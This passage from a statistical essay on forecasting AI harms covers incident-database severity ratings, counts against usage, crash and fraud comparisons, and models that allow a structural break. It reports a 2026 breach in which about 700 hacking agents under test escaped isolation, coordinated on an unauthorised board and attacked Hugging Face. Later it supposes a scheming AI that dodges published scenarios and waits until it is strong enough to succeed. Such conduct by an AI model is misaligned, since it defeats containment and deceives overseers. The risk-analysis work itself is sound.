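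Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and 10 have a rating of 5. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unknown amount. For direct physical harm, an event that harmed airline passengers and crew has a rating of 4 and one that harmed warehouse workers has a 2, but the first could be twice as bad as the second or hundreds of times as bad.

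An analyst estimating a tail exponent needs the ratio of each event's size to the threshold. Suppose that one in ten incidents at or above any given rating also reaches the next one, and that each step up means m times as many deaths. The tail exponent would then be

a = ln 10 / ln m

The same ratings are therefore compatible with almost any tail.

| Increase in deaths per step (m) | Tail exponent a | Chance of at least ten times the size |
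|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 0.05% |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100 times | 0.5 | 32% |

Richardson's magnitudes for wars look similar to the MIT ratings, but each step on his scale means ten times as many deaths, so he could calculate an exponent. Even if the MIT ratings had known boundaries, the top level would still combine every incident above a certain size. Raters may also disagree. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings.

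The main result of the September analysis by Giudici and colleagues is that environmental, infrastructure, property and physical harms have the most "concentrated" ratings. They suggest that these categories may deserve closer examination. Their index for environmental harm is 0.461, and the formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating for all three pathways. Their separate analysis of each pathway shows that environmental ratings cluster at the low end. The high index therefore means that nearly all incidents had little or no recorded environmental harm, and is not evidence of a heavy tail. Giudici and colleagues also warn that a higher index does not mean greater severity.

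### Why rising counts do not show rising severity

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, up from fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Williams and Scurrell's *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that the earlier edition counted 149 for 2023. The OECD monitor, which has broader coverage, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the yearly figures can change.

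These counts depend on how often people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often that use causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a rise in any one of the three would raise the count. None of the three measures how severe a typical incident is, so the count would rise even if editors added only minor incidents.

A single entry can also describe one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which American users asked a chatbot for support and it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A language model estimated that these entries described 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised a widespread problem instead of describing a particular case.

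The OECD monitor, by contrast, overcounted. Its matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about the same event can appear as a new incident.

### Fewer incidents per use and larger possible losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) argued that AI incidents were becoming rarer relative to use while the largest possible losses were growing. If both claims are right, AI could be getting more dangerous for society even as it gets safer for a typical user.

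For the first claim, they combined four measures of incidents into an index: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic. They compared it with an index of usage based on measures such as numbers of users, messages and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. When they removed any one data source, this ratio still fell by at least 69 percent. When they removed two, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations.

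These checks make it unlikely that one odd data source produced the result, but they cannot remove a bias that several sources share. For example, news coverage may grow more slowly than AI use because familiar failures attract less attention. The company disclosures also include harms that were prevented, such as by banning accounts before anyone used them to do damage.

The data that best match incidents to use come from a single company, OpenAI. From 2024 to 2025, its content moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. The combined index implies an average fall of 56 percent a year. Trout and colleagues point out that better detection of misuse could explain the smaller fall. They also acknowledge that they have only three years of data and that their incident index combines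 very different things. Some decline in incidents relative to use is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Mengesha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share would have fallen from 60 to 33 percent. But that fall comes entirely from OpenAI's figures for how its own models responded to "challenging" conversations. The researchers applied those figures to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for errors in their estimates, they estimate a 59 percent probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

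The claim about growing losses rests mostly on examples. Trout and colleagues begin with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, then cite a solar company that sued Google over AI-generated claims that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. This progression depends on where the list starts, since a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash in 2016. Trout and colleagues are mainly interested in newer, general-purpose AI, which is a good reason to leave out cars, but excluding them leaves a very short record.

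More incidents would also tend to produce a larger maximum loss, even if the distribution of severity stayed the same. For n events from a power law with tail exponent a, the typical size of the largest is proportional to n^(1/a). If the number of incidents rose 3.8-fold, as in their index, the largest loss would typically be 3.8 times as large with an exponent of 1 and 14 times as large with an exponent of 0.5.

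Trout and colleagues make a better argument, based on how losses could spread. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could affect many customers at once. They also note that recent models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system. These are good reasons to expect larger losses, but they don't measure the tail of the loss distribution.

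### A test that compares like with like

A better test would compare the same kind of harm with and without AI over the same period. The analyst would choose a harm with good records from before AI, preferably one where the same authority collects reports of cases with and without AI. The analyst would then match the two groups by exposure, such as miles driven on similar roads or payments handled by similar companies.

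The analyst would then fix a threshold in deaths or money before looking at the largest losses. Setting it afterwards would make it easy to include one striking AI case and exclude a similar case without AI. If N is the number of losses above the threshold and E is the exposure, the comparison of frequencies is

rate ratio = (N_AI / E_AI) / (N_other / E_other)

The analyst would estimate the tail exponents separately, using the same threshold for both groups. A single average would hide the difference between frequency and severity. Suppose there are 100 losses above the threshold without AI, with a tail exponent of 1, and 50 with AI over the same exposure, with an exponent of 2/3. AI halves the number of losses above the threshold, but the expected number of losses at least a thousand times the threshold is five times as high. Detecting a difference of this size between the exponents would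 take about 100 losses in each group.

Reporting is the hardest part to correct because larger incidents attract more attention. If the chance that someone reports an incident grows as x^c, where x is its size, the recorded data will have a tail exponent of

recorded exponent = a − c

until incidents become so large that everyone reports them. If a tenfold larger incident is twice as likely to be reported, c is about 0.3. A real exponent of 1 would then look like 0.7. Comparing AI incidents from news reports with older losses from insurance records could therefore make AI's tail look heavier when the two are the same.

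Two databases can help to estimate how many incidents both missed. If they find incidents independently, the total is approximately

total = (number in the first × number in the second) / number in both

With 300 incidents in one database, 400 in the other and 120 in both, the estimated total is 1,000. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor rely on many of the same news reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If shared sources raised the overlap to 200, the estimate would fall to 600. Hospital, court or insurance records would be a better second source because they do not depend on news coverage.

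### Road crashes

Road crashes are a good first case because governments have counted them for decades. In the United States, companies must also report serious crashes involving automated driving systems to the federal regulator. The analyst should compare fully automated cars with human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. Cars with driver assistance belong in a separate group because a person is still responsible for driving them.

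The comparison should count only crashes that cause death or serious injury. Companies may have to report minor collisions that human drivers would never mention, so counting every collision would make automated cars look worse. The analyst also has to decide in advance how to treat a crash in which a human driver hits a stationary automated car.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026. American roads average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would lead to 2.4 deaths on average, with a 9 percent chance of none. A record of no deaths would therefore be only moderate evidence that driverless cars are safer. Serious injuries are much more common, so a difference in their frequency would be detectable sooner.

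Comparing deaths per crash would do little to assess the risk of catastrophe, because a single crash seldom kills more than a few people, whether a person or software is driving. The greater concern is that a faulty software update could make thousands of self-driving cars fail in the same way. To study this risk, analysts should count all crashes caused by one fault as a single event. Conventional cars provide a comparison because they can also share defects, such as General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which were linked to at least 124 deaths. Analysts could then compare deaths per shared defect, adjusting for the number of cars and the time until repair.

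### Fraud and cyberattacks

Fraud has a larger range of losses and a long record, but it's much harder to tell which cases involved AI. In 2024, Americans reported about 860,000 internet crimes to the FBI, slightly fewer than in 2023, while reported losses rose by about a third to more than $16 billion. The average loss per report therefore rose sharply, but we cannot attribute that increase to AI because the totals do not separate out crimes that involved it.

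Counts of attacks that use AI have a different problem, which is that they can rise even if the total number of attacks does not. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89 percent in a year. The same increase would appear if there were 1,000 attacks every year and the number involving AI rose from 100 to 189. Criminals may have adopted AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

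Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether harm per exposure had risen or fallen for cyberattacks or for scams using deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people. Attackers do not disclose how many people they target, and failed attempts usually go unreported. The researchers could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud, but only by using a much broader population than the one criminals targeted.

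A more manageable comparison would cover one type of fraud, such as payment requests from someone impersonating an executive. In February 2024, an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, but impersonators had already stolen large sums by email. The analyst would need a threshold, such as $100,000, and insurance claims from companies of similar size, including failed attempts where possible.

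Investigators should not know the size of a theft when they determine whether the criminals used AI. Otherwise, they may look harder for AI in the largest cases, which would make the tail of AI-assisted losses look heavier. Missed cases of AI use would instead make thefts with and without AI look more alike. Criminals may also save their best tools for the richest targets, so even a careful comparison could confuse the effect of AI with the effect of choosing richer victims.

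### Counting the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

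An incident database would probably record an attack by 700 AI agents as one event. Counting each agent separately would add more incidents than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025. The apparent frequency of AI attacks therefore depends heavily on how they are counted. Neither count measures the harm, because 700 agents do not necessarily cause 700 times as much damage as one.

Counting the agents separately would also exaggerate how much the breach reveals about their behaviour. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, the share that joined, about 58 percent, would have a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points. But the agents had much in common and could influence each other. If ρ is the correlation between the decisions of any two agents, n of them provide as much information as

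effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of agents out of 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 would increase the standard error to about 16 percentage points. Analysts cannot estimate the correlation from one breach, because they would need to see how much the share of agents joining the attack varies across several separate groups. If the same test were repeated, almost none or almost all of the agents might join.

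The same problem can affect incidents at companies that have never been in contact, because one flaw in a model they all use can cause failures at all of them in the same week. A Poisson model would treat these failures as independent and greatly underestimate the chance of such a cluster. The safest approach is to count one event per common cause, measure its size by the total harm to outsiders, and record the number of agents and companies separately. Attacks by people need to be counted the same way, since one criminal can use thousands of infected computers.

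### Observations that would favour continuity or a break

The matched comparison could produce evidence against either side of the dispute. The table lists results that would favour each side if they appeared in several kinds of harm, after corrections for exposure and reporting.

| Measurement | Would favour continuity | Would favour a break |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | The same with and without AI, within a margin set in advance | Lower with AI |
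| Harm from one shared fault | Similar to the harm from earlier product defects | Much greater, with many users of one model affected together |
| Largest loss | Grows about as fast as the number of events predicts | Grows much faster |
| Time needed to stop the harm | Falls as fast as the harm speeds up | Stays the same or falls more slowly |

A change in frequency alone would not show that the tail had changed. The evidence for a break would be more convincing if the tail exponent fell most where AI systems acted with the least supervision, because better reporting of AI incidents in general would not readily explain that pattern. The evidence would also be stronger if the difference appeared soon after companies adopted AI and shrank when they restored human checks. Equal exponents would be good evidence for continuity only if there were enough large losses to rule out a meaningful difference.

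## Forecasting when the process may have changed

It would take years to record enough large losses for a matched comparison of harms with and without AI, and insurers and governments need forecasts sooner. They can still make partial use of the historical curve by letting it change over time, giving recent events more weight, or averaging over forecasts with and without a break. They can also turn to scenarios and expert judgement. Each method replaces the assumption that the process is stationary with a different assumption.

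### Letting the parameters vary

In a time-varying extreme-value model, the parameters depend on the date or on a covariate, a measured quantity such as temperature that may drive the change. A simple version for the tail exponent is

ln a(t) = b₀ + b₁t

where t is the date and b₁ is the proportional rate at which the exponent changes. The arrival rate can have a similar equation. The analyst supplies the dates and sizes of events, along with any covariate, and gets a separate forecast for each date. *Global changes in 20‐year, 50‐year, and 100‐year river floods* uses a model of this type to estimate how the size of the 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, has changed. It also estimates how often a flood that counted as a 100-year event in 1970 occurs now.

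Adding a trend parameter makes forecasts less precise. Suppose the 51 large interstate wars had begun at even intervals over 181 years. If the exponent is constant, the logarithm of its estimate has a standard error of 0.14, or about 14 percent. With a trend, the standard error is 0.28 at the end of the record and 0.40 fifty years later. Even if the fitted trend were zero, the 95 percent range for the exponent fifty years later would run from 0.24 to 1.17. A large war's chance of reaching a thousand times the threshold could then be from 0.03 to 19 percent, compared with 0.9 to 7 percent under a constant exponent.

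On average, including a trend improves the forecast only if the true slope is larger than its standard error. In this example, the exponent would have to rise or fall by about 30 percent per century. But a test at the 5 percent level would detect a trend of that size only about 17 percent of the time. An analyst who includes only statistically significant trends will therefore often leave out one that would have improved the forecast.

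The problem is worse for AI because a covariate for AI use is zero throughout the historical record of war. The analyst cannot estimate its effect from that record and has to use another source.

### The dispute in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued about this choice for longer than AI forecasters have, because engineers use records of past floods to design dams and bridges that will stand for decades. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) defend their 2008 claim that climate change has made stationarity untenable in water planning. They base the claim on physics. Warmer air can hold more water, and warming also changes rainfall intensity, evaporation and the amount of water stored as snow.

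They separate a quantity such as a river's yearly flow into changing and unchanging parts:

Z(t) = m(t) + s(t) × z(t)

Here m and s change with the climate, while z is random with a fixed distribution. Stationarity is still a useful assumption for z, but not for the flow Z that engineers must plan for.

Engineers had long adjusted their calculations for dams, deforestation and urban growth, and they could test those adjustments on other rivers. Adjustments for climate change are harder to test because there is only one global climate, and no known past period had such a rapid rise in greenhouse gases.

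Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) replied in *Stationarity is undead* that more flexible models can add more uncertainty than they remove. They revisited three published river analyses from the United States and added confidence intervals. When analysts infer the form of a trend from the data alone, the choice of form becomes another source of error, and the forecasts may be no more accurate. A wrong choice can easily give physically inconsistent results.

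A time-varying model also assumes that its trend will continue throughout the structure's life. Serinaldi and Kilsby therefore recommend one only where a well-defined mechanism drives the change. Otherwise, they prefer a stationary model with a proper estimate of its uncertainty, including the possibility that wet or dry years come in long runs.

Milly and colleagues accept that extra parameters make estimates less precise, but question whether that is a reason to ignore climate change. A trend that can't be detected today could become large while a dam is still in use, so they worry about missing a real trend as well as about false alarms. They would look for the trend by combining flood records with climate theory, models and expert opinion. They also note that some critics would keep a stationary model but widen its uncertainty to allow for climate change. The model would then no longer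 be stationary, because its distribution would be wider for the future than for the past.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) would use a time-varying model when the changes in a river basin are known, such as the growth of its urban area. When the changes are unknown, they would treat the basin's characteristics as random variables in a stationary model.

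*Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding* reports that British practice was similar. Estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges assumed stationarity, and only mean sea level was routinely treated as changing. Mean sea level probably also best meets Serinaldi and Kilsby's condition, since its rise is steady and has well-understood causes.

Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, point out that a time-varying model may describe past floods better, but flood managers need to predict future ones. They conclude that American evidence supports an "updated stationarity thesis". An updated model uses the trend to estimate today's parameters and then holds them fixed.

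AI does not yet justify a time-varying model by Serinaldi and Kilsby's standard, because no well-tested mechanism links AI to the tail of the severity distribution. But their alternative, a constant model with wider error bars, is also poorly suited to AI. It works for floods because the record comes from the same river whose future floods the engineer wants to predict. The record of war comes from a different source of harm than AI, so widening the error bars around the exponent for war would not add AI to the model.

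### Giving recent events more weight

A simpler approach is to keep the same model but give recent events more weight, for example by halving an event's weight for every ten years of its age. For large interstate wars, this leaves about as much information as eight equally weighted wars, so the standard error of the exponent rises from 14 percent to 35 percent.

If the date of a possible break is known, the analyst can use it to choose weights. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) keeps all the data but gives each period between breaks its own weight. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the average squared error of the forecasts.

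The same reasoning applies to tail exponents. Suppose there are n₁ events before the break and n₂ after it, and the logarithms of the two true exponents differ by Δ. The analyst averages the logarithms of the two estimates. The weight on the older estimate that minimises the expected squared error is

w = (1/n₂) / (Δ² + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The table uses the earlier example of 33 large wars before 1940 and 18 afterwards. Errors are in logarithms, so an error of 0.20 is about 20 percent.

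| True ratio of exponents | Best weight on older wars | Typical error with best weight | Typical error with recent wars only | Typical error with all wars pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 41% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Old data can improve a forecast even after the process has changed, because a small bias from including them may do less harm than discarding two-thirds of the record. After a large change, however, pooling all the data is much worse than using recent wars alone.

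The formula requires the size of the break, which the analyst usually doesn't know. It also fails when there is no recent data, because the weight on the older record approaches 100 percent as n₂ approaches zero, however large the break is. There is no such data for AI catastrophes, so this method would return the historical forecast.

### Averaging over a possible break

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) presents a forecasting method that allows for future breaks. The method divides the past into regimes, periods in which the parameters stay the same. It treats each regime's parameters as a random draw from a shared distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the past regimes. The next regime will probably resemble the past ones if they were similar to each other, but the forecast after a new break is much less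 certain if they were very different.

As Pesaran and colleagues explain, the analyst forecasts with the latest parameters in case no break occurs, and with new draws from the shared distribution in case one does. The final forecast is an average weighted by the probability of each case. If q is the chance of staying in the current regime each year and at most one break occurs, the forecast for a date h years ahead is

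forecast = q^h × (current regime) + (1 − q^h) × (new regime)

If the chance of a break is 1 percent each year, the new regime gets 10 percent of the weight after ten years and 39 percent after fifty. The full method also allows for several future breaks and averages over different numbers of past breaks. It forecast interest rates on US Treasury bills better than methods that ignored breaks, especially at long horizons.

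Interest rates provide many observations for estimating each regime. War provides far fewer. If the statistics of war changed around 1910 and 1950, there have been only three regimes since the early nineteenth century. Even if we knew each regime's exponent exactly, the 95 percent range for the true spread between regimes would run from about half to six times the observed spread. With so few regimes, the forecast depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

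The method also assumes that the next break will resemble earlier ones. If AI takes over decisions that people made in every past war, the new parameters may lie far outside the distribution estimated from those wars.

### Borrowing a similar distribution

Analysts can also build the changed process from judgement. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts with a "lookalike", a distribution from a similar process without AI, and adds a small chance of extreme failure:

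F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) F_old(x) + ε F_extreme(x)

Each F(x) is the chance that a loss or delay is no larger than x. Experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part, then revise them as AI data arrive. In another version, the analyst starts with the old distribution unchanged and switches to a heavier-tailed one if the old one fits new data badly.

Perrier illustrates the method with an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Robots reduce the average picking time from 10 to 8 units but have a 2 percent chance of failing and causing a heavy-tailed delay. One simulation links the stages through correlations between their outcomes. Another moves each stage between normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

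| Simulation and result | No AI | AI in picking only | AI in all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated outcomes, average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Correlated outcomes, average of worst 5% | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Failure states, average | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Failure states, average of worst 5% | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically improves the average but makes the tail heavier. Of the four comparisons with the business without AI, only the one with correlated outcomes and AI in all three stages fits that description. In the same simulation, using AI only for picking improves both the average and the worst cases, while in the simulation with failure states, AI makes both worse. Perrier chose the extreme failures as an input, so the heavier tails are not evidence about real AI systems.

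The choice of distribution for extreme errors also needs checking. For demand forecasting, the supposedly extreme errors average 3.7 percentage points, while the AI system's ordinary errors average about 8 in size, so the rare failures are usually smaller than the normal ones.

The lookalike method suits frequent operations because ε is the share of operations that fail badly. If ε is 2 percent, about 150 operations give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad failure. If ε is one in a million, the same chance requires about 3 million operations, which a large warehouse could record. For events that could happen only a few times a century, the data would arrive far too slowly to correct the experts' judgments.

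### Scenarios with a constant arrival rate

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for events that nobody has seen. The method was inspired by an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate losses from detailed imaginary attacks. One scenario specified a street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in a car bomb and the direction of the wind.

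For AI, one group would write scenarios of this kind, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each would occur and how much damage it would do. The organisers would combine these estimates with those for events on record, publish the result and begin another round. Separating the groups lets the underwriters give a frightening story a low probability. The estimate from all the scenarios is

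expected loss per year = Σ (arrival rate × average loss)

This sum requires scenarios that do not overlap. Two stories about the same pathogen in different cities could otherwise count one risk twice.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate that analysts who ignore imagined events will underestimate risk, but their calculation compares those analysts with the underwriters, not with the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that the errors average zero, although there is no real event to check this against.

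Carpenter and colleagues model losses as a compound Poisson process. Like Richardson's model of war, it has a constant arrival rate and a fixed severity distribution, so their method for unprecedented events still assumes stationarity. They warn against treating the worst event so far as the worst possible, and they accept that the loss distribution may change over the long run, but their basic model does not include such a change.

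The assumption of a constant rate matters most when the use of AI is growing quickly. For events on record, the method estimates the rate by dividing the number of events by the length of the record. If the true rate doubles every two years, the next decade should have 32 times as many events as the last one, but the method predicts the same number.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real events are probably "self-exciting", meaning that one event makes others more likely. For instance, a newly discovered flaw could lead to a series of attacks. Suppose events average one per decade, and each soon triggers an average of half an event more. The table compares this with independent events at the same average rate.

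| Events in a decade | Independent events | Self-exciting events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The expected loss is the same whether or not events are self-exciting, which partly supports the paper's claim that its main argument survives if events are correlated. But if events are self-exciting, a decade with five or more of them is over ten times as likely, and a quiet decade is less reassuring.

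A misaligned AI system could also respond to the forecast. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that it might avoid the harmful actions that people have imagined and prepared for, and choose others. Publishing a scenario could then make it less likely and make scenarios nobody has written more likely. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for underwriters to share information.

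One argument for the Poisson model is that a scheming system would avoid making its next harmful act predictable from earlier ones. This supports assuming that events are independent, but not that their rate is constant. A system that waited until it was powerful enough to succeed would produce a rising rate, even if its earlier behaviour gave no warning.

### How much weight to give a break

A small example shows how a historical curve and a judgement about change combine. Suppose the curve gives a certain catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance per decade, while a changed process would give it a 5 percent chance. If w is the probability that the process has changed, the forecast is

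P = (1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 5%

If a forecaster assigns a 5 percent probability to the process having changed, the historical curve contributes 0.095 percentage points to the forecast and the changed process contributes 0.25. The total is about 0.35 percent, and about 72 percent of it comes from the process the forecaster considers unlikely.

| Weight on a changed process | Chance per decade | Share from the changed process |
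|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 34% |
| 2% | 0.20% | 51% |
| 5% | 0.35% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 20% | 1.08% | 93% |

If two forecasters agree on the history, but one assigns a 1 percent chance to the process having changed and the other assigns 20 percent, their forecasts will differ sevenfold. Better historical data would not bring them much closer. If the chance of a change is 5 percent, reducing the historical probability to zero would lower the overall forecast only from 0.35 to 0.25 percent.

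The 5 percent chance under the changed process is also a judgement. If it were 1 percent, the total would be 0.15 percent, and if it were 20 percent, the total would be 1.1 percent. A forecaster should therefore publish the weight and both probabilities along with the total, so that readers who expect a break for different reasons can substitute their own numbers.

Years without a catastrophe will lower the weight only slowly. A weight of 5 percent should fall to about 4.8 percent after a decade without one, and to about 3.1 percent after a century. A single catastrophe should raise it to 72 percent, but the new forecast would come too late to warn of that event. Comparing smaller AI incidents with earlier harms could change the weight sooner.

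The historical record is still useful in such a forecast. It provides nearly all of the estimate for anyone who thinks a change very unlikely, and more than half if the weight given to a change, w, is below about 2 percent. The frequency of past changes can also help set w. In the hypothetical sample described earlier, 3 of 30 major changes had made the tail heavier, and the range for the true share was about 2 to 27 percent. Using that range for w would give forecasts from 0.2 to 1.4 percent.

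Past events can also help forecast the changed process. Past epidemics, for example, can help predict how a pathogen designed with AI would spread. The shape of the historical tail can also help test whether the process has changed. If the changed process has a tail exponent of 0.6, close to that for war, events a thousandth as large should be about 63 times as frequent, or roughly three per decade. If the historical curve has the same exponent, a decade without any of these smaller events should reduce the probability assigned to the changed process from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. This test works only if the changed process produces small disasters as well as large ones, which Dickens denies for superintelligent AI.
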